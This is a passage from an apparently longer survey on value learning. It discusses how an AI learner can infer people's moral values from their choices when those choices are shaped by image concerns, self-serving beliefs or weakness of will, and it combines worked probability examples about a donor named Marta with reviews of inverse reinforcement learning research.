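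| What she endorses on reflection | She had already done her share | Refuse | Give |

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates three versions of this approach: a programme for deriving preferences from choices, the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the claim that preferences are just patterns of choice. Beck rejects the last of these. One objection is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the person believed. Sam, who swallows a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, has not revealed a taste for wasabi. Marta may similarly have mistaken the February letter for an advertisement. The other objection is that if her preference were just her choice, it could not explain why she made it.

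The assumption also gives no clear answer if both of her choices were private, since she gave once and refused once. An economist could make them consistent by describing the options more finely. Beck discusses an example by Thoma in which someone drinks coffee one day and tea the next, before an important meeting. The choices are consistent if the options are "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting". Likewise, Marta might value a first gift each winter but not a second. But fine enough descriptions can make any record of choices consistent, which leads back to the greedy explanation, in which she wants whatever she does. Socrates held a related view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, that nobody who knows of a better course of action will continue with a worse one. If so, Marta can choose the worse option only because she doesn't know of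 the better one.

Most philosophers have thought that people do lapse. Stroud and Svirsky (2019) explain in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that philosophers have generally used "weak-willed action" to mean an act against one's own better judgement. This gives the learner a direct test. If Marta thinks she ought to have given in February, her failure to give was a lapse.

Philosophers disagree about what such a lapse involves. Richard Holton argued that weakness of will ordinarily means breaking a resolution. In an example from *What in the world is weakness of will?*, a smoker admits that stopping would be best but has never resolved to stop, so she acts against her judgement without breaking a resolution. If Holton is right, the learner should check whether Marta had planned to give every month. Stroud and Svirsky report that Holton later became less sure that people ordinarily understand weakness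 of will this way. Whatever people call it, a broken plan would be useful evidence of a lapse, with the advantage that Marta would have made the plan before the letter arrived.

In *Strong-willed Akrasia*, Yao considers whether someone can act against their best judgement with a strong will. Suppose Marta thinks she ought to give to the appeal again, but saves the money for her sister's visit and steadily resists her own arguments. Her judgement favours giving, but her persistence suggests that she also values something else. On Donald Davidson's account, as Tenenbaum describes it in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, a weak-willed person judges one option better, all things considered, but also judges unconditionally that the other is better. Many philosophers reject the claim about the unconditional judgement. If Davidson is right, though, Marta holds two conflicting judgements,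 and the learner has to know which one it has asked her about.

Asking whether Marta "should" have given may also be too crude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) defines supererogatory acts as morally good but not strictly required. A second gift may be supererogatory, in which case Marta would agree that giving was better but deny that refusing was wrong. A planner with one moral weight and random mistakes can't represent this, because it treats every failure to choose the better option as an error.

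An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as helping people in need, without fixing when or how much they must help. According to *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023), fulfilling such a duty consists in forming certain attitudes. If so, one refusal shows very little about a person's values, since Marta could care about famine relief and still choose not to give in February.

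A longer record would partly help the learner. Suppose Marta receives twelve appeals a year and answers three. If she had an independent one-in-four chance of giving each time, she would give exactly three times in about 26 percent of years, and the chance of her doing so five years in a row would be about 1 in 900. Five such years would be good evidence of a limit, but they would not show whether she believes her duty ends at three gifts or treats three gifts as permission to ignore an obligation she still accepts. The belief would belong in her reward function, while the permission, which is moral licensing, would belong in the planner. If both produce the same record, only a normative assumption can separate them.

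Her own judgement is the natural source of that assumption, but believing in a limit saves her money, and Batson found some evidence that people adjust their standards to fit what they have done. Her remark in February that she ought to have given is more credible because it doesn't excuse her.

The learner could assume that Marta's values show in **her judgement without knowing her role**. This assumption removes that incentive, much as comparing both roles did in the motorcycle case. But it may also leave no room for acts beyond duty, because whatever did the most good would be required. If a gift takes 1 unit of well-being from the donor and gives the recipient 10, someone with an even chance of being either would gain 4.5 units on average from a rule that donors must give. The same reasoning supports further gifts until giving hurts the donor as much as it helps the recipient. Marta could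 avoid this by judging as a moral adviser instead of weighing her own odds, and saying that even people in need can't demand everything from a donor. But then the learner depends on her moral judgement again, and not knowing her role serves only as a check on it.

**What she endorses on reflection.** People are often unsure what they value, and thinking about it can help. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. That is a reason to give Marta her week, but it doesn't settle how she should spend it. She may call her refusal a lapse if she begins with the people who went hungry in February, but endorse the limit if she begins with how much she already gives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values.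 They also describe people who changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one.

The learner would do better to ask for Marta's reasons as well as her conclusion. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct preferences from reasons and values. De Font-Reaulx shows how one value can be evidence for another. If Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu, a learner that knows this can predict what she will want when no vaccine is available. Similarly, if Marta gives because people are starving, and she knows they are still starving in February, her reason supports a second gift, but it doesn't if she gives because everyone should contribute a share.

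Reasons can also rest on mistakes. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. Similarly, Marta might have refused to give because she wrongly thought the famine was over. It would be odd for an assistant to honour that refusal, but correcting a factual belief is easier to justify than correcting a principle. A learner has most reason to infer an error of principle when Marta calls the refusal a mistake, she had nothing to gain from saying so, and her reasons for the January gift apply equally in February.

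### Learning biases from data

Designers could try to avoid choosing an error model by having the system learn one. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training a neural network to imitate how an agent plans. They accepted that the problem cannot be solved without assumptions, and looked for weak ones. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments, and also either that the agent is close to rational or that the learner knows what the agent wanted in some of the tasks.

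Shah and colleagues simulated agents that moved around a grid in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. One of the six kinds of agent was rational, and the others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident in various ways. Each kind also had a version that acted with random noise. The learner received 8,000 examples of behaviour and inferred what each agent wanted. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on those inferences.

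| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that agents are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting close to rational | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the assumption that agents are close to rational, the learner can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who flees its opposite, and it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. A designer who selected a model by its predictions would still have chosen this version, because it predicted behaviour best. When the agent was rational, this version predicted 72.4 percent of moves in new grids, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started with the assumption.

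The gains from learning biases were modest. All the methods in the table used a neural network that only approximated planning. When the agent was rational, an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better for all five biased agents without noise, even though it wrongly treated them as rational. It failed badly with several of the noisy agents, so much of the benefit of learning came from coping with noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that these biases did so little damage because an agent that eventually reaches the best square still reveals its goal to a learner. Leo never reaches the generous option, so his record contains no such clue.

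Their assumptions are also harder to defend for moral conduct. Exley and Kessler's participants stopped making convenient mistakes when they had nothing to gain, so a planner learned from neutral tasks would miss this self-serving bias. Assuming that people are close to rational would mean mistaking common selfishness for a value. To use tasks with known rewards, researchers would first have to know how much a person values a stranger receiving $5.

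### What newer methods add

Schwarzer and colleagues showed in 2025 that a learner can infer rewards without a model of the planner. Their method trains on many examples of behaviour, each labelled with the true reward function, and learns to predict the reward function directly from the behaviour. It came close to the maximum score on the grids that Shah and colleagues had used. In a simulated robot task, it inferred what an arm should pick up and where to put it from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for getting the object close to its goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. The method also worked for arms that always reached for the wrong place, provided the error was consistent enough to reverse.

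This would be enough to infer an anti-greedy Leo's values if the training examples included people like him with correct labels. But the labels would then contain the normative assumption, because whether the system learned to treat February refusals as lapses or as limits would depend on how someone had labelled them. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that their method approaches the best possible inference only if people behave the same way when it is used as they did in training. They may not do so once they know that a system is drawing conclusions about their morals.

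Banerjee and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025. They assumed that the learner knows what drivers want, and estimated only what drivers overlook. In simulations based on real traffic scenes, 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three attentional biases. They also simulated a driver who ignores ice, and tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain this behavior by adding a reward for driving on ice. The best-fitting model drove too erratically and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the simulated driver had crossed about equally often.

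This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorem allows a separate reward for every act in every situation. Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of reward, and that restriction made the bias visible. A similar restriction would help with Marta's button. If we assume that her values can depend on what people receive but not on whether a screen displays it, the difference between her informed and uninformed choices must come from the planner. That assumption seems safe, but it would be much less safe to assume that her values can't depend on how much she has already given, since we would then have to treat every limit on her duty as an error.

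Another possible assumption is that mistakes fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well, and proves that a predictor can recover their rewards in some settings but not in others. Practice should help a driver who keeps sliding on ice, but it gives Leo no reason to change, because his supposed mistake earns him money.

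Experiments can separate some biases that observation can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose Marta chooses among charities and mistakes 30 percent of failed projects for successes. A charity that succeeds half the time will seem to her to succeed 65 percent of the time, so she will behave exactly like an unbiased donor whose charity does succeed that often. In simulations of such fixed biases, no method of classifying people from their choices did better than chance.

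Confirmation bias is easier to detect, because the person dismisses more failures the more confident they already are. If the observer makes the person's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person abandons it, while a biased person keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 rounds were enough to distinguish the two reliably when the observer also controlled the choices, and 27 when the person chose freely. The same test can reveal nothing about some fixed biases, such as overlooking successes. Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that systems should never fabricate results. The test also depends on how the observer interprets loyalty. A donor who stands by a charity after many failures may be ignoring the evidence, or may think the charity needs support most when it is failing.

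## How much the choice of error model changes the answer

A learner could conclude from the same two choices that Marta probably cares a good deal about strangers or that she probably doesn't, depending on which error models it considers. Suppose she plays the hidden-information game again. When she can see that her interests conflict with the stranger's, she chooses $5 each over $6 for herself and $1 for the stranger. When the payoffs are hidden and there is a 50% chance of conflict, she takes the $6 without pressing the button to reveal them. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

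### Four explanations of two choices

The learner considers moral weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and starts with even odds between them. It assumes noisy rationality with β = 2, so Marta picks one of two options with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × how much more that option is worth to her))

It also assumes that if she looks, she takes whichever option is best for her. It leaves out the possibility that she takes the $5 without looking, which is never her best choice.

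With a weight of 0.5, sharing is worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 to her and openly taking the $6 is worth 6.5, so she shares with probability 0.881. When the payoffs are hidden, taking the $6 gives the stranger $3 on average, so it is worth 7.5 to her. If she looked, she would share if the payoffs conflicted (7.5) and take the $6 if they didn't (8.5), which averages 8. Not looking is worth 0.5 less than looking, so she stays ignorant with probability 0.269. She makes both choices with probability 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237.

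With a weight of 0.1, sharing is worth 5.5 and taking the $6 is worth 6.1, so she shares with probability 0.231. She would take the $6 whatever the button showed, so looking and not looking are both worth 6.3, and she stays ignorant with probability 0.5. The probability that she both shares and stays ignorant is 0.116. If these are the only two explanations, the probability that her weight is 0.5 is 0.237/(0.237 + 0.116), or 0.67.

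The learner now adds a third explanation, in which Marta has a weight of 0.1 and also suffers an image cost of 2 whenever she knowingly takes the $6 at the stranger's expense. Knowingly taking the $6 is then worth 4.1 to her, so she shares with probability 0.943. If she looked, she would share in a conflict, so looking is worth 6.0 on average, while not looking is worth 6.3. She therefore stays ignorant with probability 0.646, and the probability that she makes both choices, sharing and staying ignorant, is 0.609. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of the higher weight falls to 0.25.

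The learner then adds the possibility that Marta has a weight of 0.5 but believes, in her own favour, that the probability of a conflict is only 0.1. This is a strong distortion, with an ω of about 2.2 in the belief formula. She still shares with probability 0.881 when she sees the payoffs. When they are hidden, she expects the stranger to get $4.60 if she takes the $6, so not looking is worth 8.3 and looking is worth 8.4. She stays ignorant with probability 0.450, and she does both with probability 0.397. The probability of the higher weight rises again to 0.47.

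| Explanation added | Shares when informed | Takes $6 without looking | Both | Probability that her weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5, random mistakes | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.237 | |
| Weight 0.1, random mistakes | 0.231 | 0.500 | 0.116 | 0.67 |
| Weight 0.1, image cost | 0.943 | 0.646 | 0.609 | 0.25 |
| Weight 0.5, self-serving belief | 0.881 | 0.450 | 0.397 | 0.47 |

These differences would change what a system did for Marta. If the system doesn't count image as one of her values, sharing in a conflict gains her 1 when her weight is 0.5 and loses her 0.6 when it is 0.1, so the system should share if the probability of the higher weight is above 0.375. It would share if it considered two explanations, take the $6 if it considered three, and share again if it considered all four.

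Part of this swing comes from the priors, because giving every explanation equal probability favours whichever weight has more explanations. Here two of the three explanations have a weight of 0.1, so the higher weight starts at a probability of one third instead of one half. If the learner kept even odds on the weights and split the lower weight's half between random mistakes and image, it would end at 0.40 and share.

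The effect of the error model is easier to see if the learner assumes one planner for both weights and keeps the even odds.

| Planner assumed for both weights | Probability that her weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes only | 0.67 |
| Random mistakes and an image cost of 2 | 0.31 |
| Random mistakes and a belief that conflict is 10% likely | 0.77 |

Adjusting β would not make up for a missing image term, although Horter and colleagues mention methods that fit a single β to account for systematic bias across different kinds of human feedback. Free information never makes a person worse off if she cares only about outcomes, so random mistakes can't make her stay ignorant more than half the time, whatever her moral weight. The version of Marta with an image term stays ignorant 65 percent of the time.

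The list of explanations also leaves out inattention, one of the rival explanations Exley and Kessler raise. If Marta had a weight of 0.5 and overlooked the button half the time, she would make both choices with probability 0.559, almost as high as the probability with the image cost.

### A bet that would separate image from optimism

The image explanation and the self-serving belief explanation both fit Marta's choices fairly well, but they imply opposite decisions about the stranger's money. One way to separate them is to charge for staying ignorant, as Grossman and van der Weele did. Marta would pay up to 30 cents if she is protecting her image and nothing if she holds the self-serving belief. With this much noise, however, a single decision is weak evidence. At a price of 20 cents, she would pay 55 percent of the time in the first case and 35 percent of the time, by mistake, in the second,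 so one payment favours the image explanation by only 1.6 to 1.

The learner could also change the odds of a conflict. *Testing models of information avoidance with binary choice dictator games* (Feiler, 2014) varied the probability that the two people's interests aligned. Suppose the learner tells Marta that a conflict is 90 percent likely. If she has an image cost, this gives her more reason not to look, and her ignorance rises from 65 to 75 percent. If she is an optimist whose bias follows the belief formula, she now thinks a conflict is 50 percent likely, and her ignorance falls from 45 to 27 percent.

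This test works only if ignorance itself doesn't hurt a person's image. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more often when the selfish choice is unlikely to harm anyone. Optimists would do this, but people with image concerns might too, if not looking seems worse when harm is likely.

The learner could measure Marta's belief more directly by offering her a bet after she has taken the $6. The bet pays $1 if her interests and the stranger's aligned and costs her $3 if they conflicted. If she thinks a conflict was 10 percent likely, the bet is worth 60 cents to her and she accepts with probability 0.77. If she thinks the odds were even, it is worth minus $1 and she accepts with probability 0.12. If the learner considers all four explanations, an acceptance would raise the probability of the higher weight from 0.47 to 0.79, and the system would share. A refusal would lower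 it to 0.32, and the system would take the $6.

The bet works because the learner can safely assume that Marta wants to win it, so her answer shows what she believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used the same idea to infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the direction of each serve to infer the server's beliefs about the chances of winning. Ordinary records of behaviour rarely allow this kind of inference. Economists therefore often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which rules out self-serving beliefs from the start.

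The learner should offer the bet after the choice, because offering it earlier could change the behaviour the learner is meant to explain. In one study that Grossman and Hua review, asking participants what they believed about other people greatly reduced ignorance.

### Simulated people with known values

Nobody can check these probabilities against a real person whose moral weight is already known. *Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gets around this problem by simulating people whose values the researchers had chosen themselves. The simulated people plan with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by looking one step ahead:

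value now = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (immediate reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The average covers everything that might happen after an action, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each simulated bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Choosing the highest value | Random mistakes |
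| Chances of each outcome | Optimism or pessimism; misjudging how far one controls chance |
| Immediate reward | Weighing losses and gains differently |
| Adding present and future reward | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| Discounting the future | Three forms of short-sightedness |

The researchers scored the learner by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the person's true values, so lower is better. Their 20 small random worlds had 64 possible sets of values, so a learner that never updated its prior would score about 4.2.

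A learner that treated a biased person as randomly mistaken could do worse than that, because log loss penalizes confidence in the wrong answer. With the Marta who forgot strangers when their payoffs were off the screen, the learner started at even odds, a log loss of 0.7. It ended at 22,000 to 1 against her true weight, a log loss of 10, so it would have served her better by ignoring her choices.

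The paper's example is a short-sighted person on a grid with one reward nearby and another further away. Because the person plans at most four steps ahead, they don't consider the distant reward and head for the near one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality treats this as a choice between the two rewards, so it infers that the near one can't be worth much less than the distant one.

If the learner knows the bias, however, biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour, because rational people with different values often do the same thing. In the random worlds, every bias except the one that weighs losses and gains differently was more revealing at some strength. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about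 speed. When the learner knew how far ahead each driver planned, it resolved about half of its uncertainty about the short-sighted drivers' values and almost none about the far-sighted drivers' values.

Random mistakes can be informative in the same way. A perfectly rational Marta shares in every open conflict whether her weight is 0.5 or 0.8, so we can't tell from her choices which weight she has. At β = 2, she would lapse about 12% of the time with a weight of 0.5 and about 1% of the time with a weight of 0.8. The moral models contain similar cases. In Ridout's model, for example, we can infer a preference from a person's choices when they form a cycle that we couldn't infer if they were consistent.

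A learner may not need to know the exact strength of a bias. In many of the simulations, a learner with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing one form of short-sightedness with another also did less damage than ignoring short-sightedness. The learner needed a precise model only to learn more from a biased person than it would from a rational one.

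In Marta's two choices, the size of the image cost the learner assumes also matters much less than whether it assumes one at all. Suppose her image cost is really 2, and the learner applies an image cost to both weights. The probability of the higher weight is 0.31 if the learner assumes the correct cost, 0.37 if it assumes a cost of 1, and 0.29 if it assumes a cost of 4. With no image cost, the probability is 0.67.

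Assuming the wrong kind of bias does more harm here than it did with short-sightedness. If the learner explained Marta's ignorance by a self-serving belief, it would arrive at 0.77, further from 0.31 than if it had assumed random mistakes. Both forms of short-sightedness make people favour close rewards, but an image cost and a self-serving belief have opposite implications for how much Marta cares, so mistaking one for the other is worse than leaving both out.

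None of the simulated biases was moral. The simulated people had no one to impress and no selfish act to excuse. The closest bias was optimism, which has the same form as the belief formula for self-serving bias. The simulations therefore give some reason to expect that a roughly correct model of self-serving beliefs would help, but no such evidence for image concerns or moral licensing.

### When small modelling errors stay small

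No error model will match a person exactly, so a designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or very wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen. They measure how wrong a model is about behaviour by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the correct probability for every action and grows as its predictions get worse.

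Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how much money to give. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whom the model describes almost perfectly but whose values the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, usually a higher one when some hidden value is higher. Suppose the learner sees a pick of 0.7 and infers a fairly high value. The person's hidden value is actually close to zero, but they have a quirk that draws them to numbers very close to 0.7. The quirk affects such a narrow range that the model is nearly right overall, but the learner's only observation falls inside that range. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the data the learner happened to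 collect.

Their positive result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch in behaviour

The average mismatch counts only situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the person's actions depends on their values, so the limit is tighter when behaviour reveals more about those values. Because the limit applies to the squared error, a designer would have to cut the mismatch to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

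The limit holds only under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising some value has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and warn that a designer who relied on the limit in such a case could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

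The hidden-information game also violates the condition, which doesn't allow a choice to be equally likely across a range of moral weights. If people make only random mistakes, anyone with a weight below 0.25 would take the $6 in both versions, so they would look half the time whether their weight is 0.2 or zero. A designer therefore can't use this result to guarantee that a better model of Marta's button would bring the inferred weight closer to the truth.

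Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in experiments. They simulated people who underestimated chance, planned too little for the future or were still learning a task, and in each case small mismatches went with small errors in the inferred values. They then asked 10 people to land a simulated spacecraft, and many crashed before reaching the landing pad because they misjudged gravity. The learner's estimate of where the pad was improved steadily as its model of the players moved from near-perfect piloting towards how they actually flew. This is encouraging, but the players had no reason to miss the pad on purpose, and the researchers knew where it was.

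Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that the squared error between two reward functions can be tiny even when the functions lead to opposite behaviour, as when one gives sharing 0.001 and keeping −0.001 and the other reverses the two values. Their own measure compares how two reward functions rank possible ways of behaving, and runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

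By this measure, noisy rationality gives no useful guarantee under even the smallest general mismatch in behaviour. Someone who barely prefers sharing and someone who barely prefers keeping both choose almost at random, so a slight mismatch can make a learner mistake one for the other. The measure ignores how strongly people care, so it counts this mistake as a complete failure even though neither person would lose much by it. The result shows a serious limit on what theory can guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a learner would do real harm.

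Skalse and Abate also find that the type of mistake matters. A wrong β does no damage, because it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. This doesn't fully apply to Marta, because the examples fix the value of her own dollar at 1. In the opening example, she has a weight of 0.8 and β = 1, and she splits the money 73 percent of the time. A learner that assumed β = 2 would infer a weight of 0.7. It would still split the money in that game, but it could choose wrongly in another game where the right decision depended on whether her weight was above 0.75.

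A tiny error in the assumptions about how much people discount the future, or about what they expect their actions to lead to, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Self-serving bias distorts people's expectations, so the second kind of error matters here. Yet in the calculation for Marta, changing the probability she gave to a conflict from 50 to 10 percent only moved the probability of the higher weight from 0.67 to 0.77. The change was small because the learner had only two possible weights on the stranger's money to choose between, whereas the theorem allows any reward function.

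Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes what can happen if it is excluded, citing a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, a system can act arbitrarily badly if its reward function leaves out some of the things that matter. If Marta's wish not to be selfish is one of her values, a learner that assumed she valued only money would leave it out.

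### Learning from people who are slightly wrong

A learner might avoid choosing between kinds of error by assuming only that people don't fall far short of their own values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach with several people at once. The learner starts with a limit on how much each person loses through mistakes, and keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. The paper proves that two standard methods can retain a fixed error even where the bound on its own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. One gives each person a separate β, and the other learns from a ranking of people by how well they performed.

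Applying the idea to Marta's two choices gives a range for her weight. If she never loses more than 0.5 by a choice, her decision to share implies a weight of at least 0.125, and her decision not to look implies a weight of at most 0.5. A limit of 0.2 narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.35. The range includes her true weight whether she forgot, hoped for the best or protected her image, provided the limit is large enough. If her weight is 0.1 and she shares to protect her image, she gives up 0.6 in value other than image. Even a limit of 0.5 would then exclude her true weight, unless the learner counts image as a value.

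Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the situations in which it watches an expert. It first tries each available situation in turn, then returns to those that would tell it most about the rewards it is still unsure of. In their experiments this required up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. Their main results assume that the expert acts optimally apart from random variation of a known size, but they also prove a result for experts who depart slightly from this. Up to a constant factor,

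loss from acting on the inferred values ≤ sampling error + the expert's own loss

More demonstrations reduce sampling error but don't remove the loss from the expert's mistakes. If the only problem is that the learner has assumed the wrong amount of random variation, the upper bound on the remaining loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 20 percent error allows four times as much loss as a 10 percent error.

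This result is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's, but it requires the expert to behave, in every situation, exactly as someone with a similar reward function would. An expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task can do this, but the Marta with an image cost does not meet the requirement if the reward function includes only money, because no moral weight would make her stay ignorant more than half the time.

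Adding image to the reward function would remove the mismatch, but Marta's own loss would then depend on whether image is one of her values. If it is, the remaining loss is zero, because she departs from her best choices only through random variation, which the learner already accounts for. If it isn't, she loses 0.6 every time she shares in the open, and a learner that copied her would repeat that loss on her behalf.

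## What AI systems that learn moral values assume about human error

Researchers have built systems that infer from behaviour how much people care about others, or which values guide them. Most of these systems assume that people's mistakes are random. If someone shares mainly to protect their image, such a system would infer that they value sharing, and it would share on their behalf.

### Altruism in a cooking game

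In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI system should learn the morals of the community it works in by watching people, as a child does. They tested the idea with a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens, each for their own score. The left chef has a shorter walk to the onions than the right chef, and can leave an onion for the other on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from cooking in a 60-second round. A program played the right chef and called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

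The participants were 190 Americans who described themselves as White and 110 who described themselves as Latino. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

The researchers then used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of noisy rationality in which people are more likely to follow a course of action the more total reward it brings. A neural network calculated the reward from 18 numbers describing the kitchen, including the chef's position and direction, the onions in the pot, whether an onion lay on the shared counter, and whether the other chef was holding one. The network trained on Latino participants gave more reward for an onion on the counter or in the other chef's hands than the network trained on White participants did. It also gave more reward for sharing relative to cooking,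 even in six new kitchens, some of which made helping take longer than cooking.

The method can recover a difference between two groups, but the researchers had only 2,958 onion trips to learn from, about ten per person. Of these, 476 (16 percent) ended in a gift. The share would be roughly the same if everyone gave away one onion in six or if one person in six gave away every onion. A learner that pools the trips would infer much the same reward function in both cases, although in the second it would describe nobody in the group.

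Sharing varied so much within each group that the standard deviation was larger than the average. Gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8 percent of the variation. Men shared more than women, and gender had about twice the effect of cultural background, so the same procedure could have produced "male values" and "female values" from the same data.

The inferred values might not have lasted long either. In the second round, everyone played the disadvantaged chef, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped then shared about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first, while the others shared about as many as before. The cultural difference was statistically significant only in the first round, the only one the researchers used for training.

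A hypocrite would be hard to detect in these data. The 18 numbers don't include the call for help or anyone who might be watching, so a person who shares only when asked, or only because researchers are recording the game, looks like someone who sometimes cares. The network also gives reward for an onion on the counter whether or not the other chef picks it up, which reasonably describes what a person wants if they want credit for helping.

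### Agents that act on their values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, separates what a value means from how much a person cares about it. The system first learns from graded comparisons what a value such as sustainability means in driving, and assumes that everyone shares this meaning. It then infers from one person's behaviour how much weight they give each value.

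In the paper's example, a short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route −5.6 overall and the motorway −5.4, and so takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient and efficiency matters more to them. The learner can infer the weights from many such choices.

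All the agents in the experiments were simulated. The firefighters, who balanced good professional practice against saving as many lives as possible, made random mistakes, while the drivers, on a map of Shanghai, made none. No agent had a self-serving bias, because the paper assumes that agents consult their values first and consider anything else, including their own needs and goals, only to break a tie. The model therefore leaves out self-interest unless the designer lists it as a value. If the list contained fairness and prosperity, and Marta took $6 while leaving a stranger $1, the system would have to infer that she cares less about fairness and more about prosperity.

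The system recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly but did less well with some of the drivers. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the system inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It wrongly attributed a concern for the environment to the driver, yet the inferred weights still predicted the driver's preferences between pairs of routes 95 percent of the time, because fast roads also tend to save fuel. Similarly, generosity and a wish to look generous lead to much the same behavior when someone is watching.

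The paper suggests that future versions could let the weights depend on context, so that a driver might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in crowded areas. This would help predict a hypocrite, who would have one set of weights in company and another when alone. But the system would still need a way to decide which set to act on. The paper also conjectures that real training data will be fairly easy to obtain by observing people guided by their values. The hidden-information game gives reason to doubt this, since many people acted fairly only when they couldn't avoid the facts.

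### Changing partners and changing motives

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer a moral weight directly. They assume that each person acts on

own reward + w × average reward of the others

where w is negative for someone hostile. They prove that watching one fixed group generally leaves the rewards ambiguous, and that watching the same people in different groups can remove nearly all of the ambiguity. This needn't take many people, since three players of a two-person game already form three pairs.

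One of the two methods assumes noisy rationality. The other, which performed significantly better, first estimates how each person behaves and then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour close to the best available, without assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. The experiments also show that a system could end up working against people if it confused what they wanted for themselves with their concern for others and then tried to act altruistically.

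Both methods assume that w stays the same whoever the partner is. A hypocrite who is generous only towards people whose opinion matters would break that assumption, because moving them between groups would change w.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a model in which a person's motive can change from one moment to the next. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, where each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off. The method gives each person a cooperative and a selfish reward function and estimates when they switch between them. About 21 percent of participants switched often. Earlier studies had put many people with erratic records like these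 into leftover categories such as "confused".

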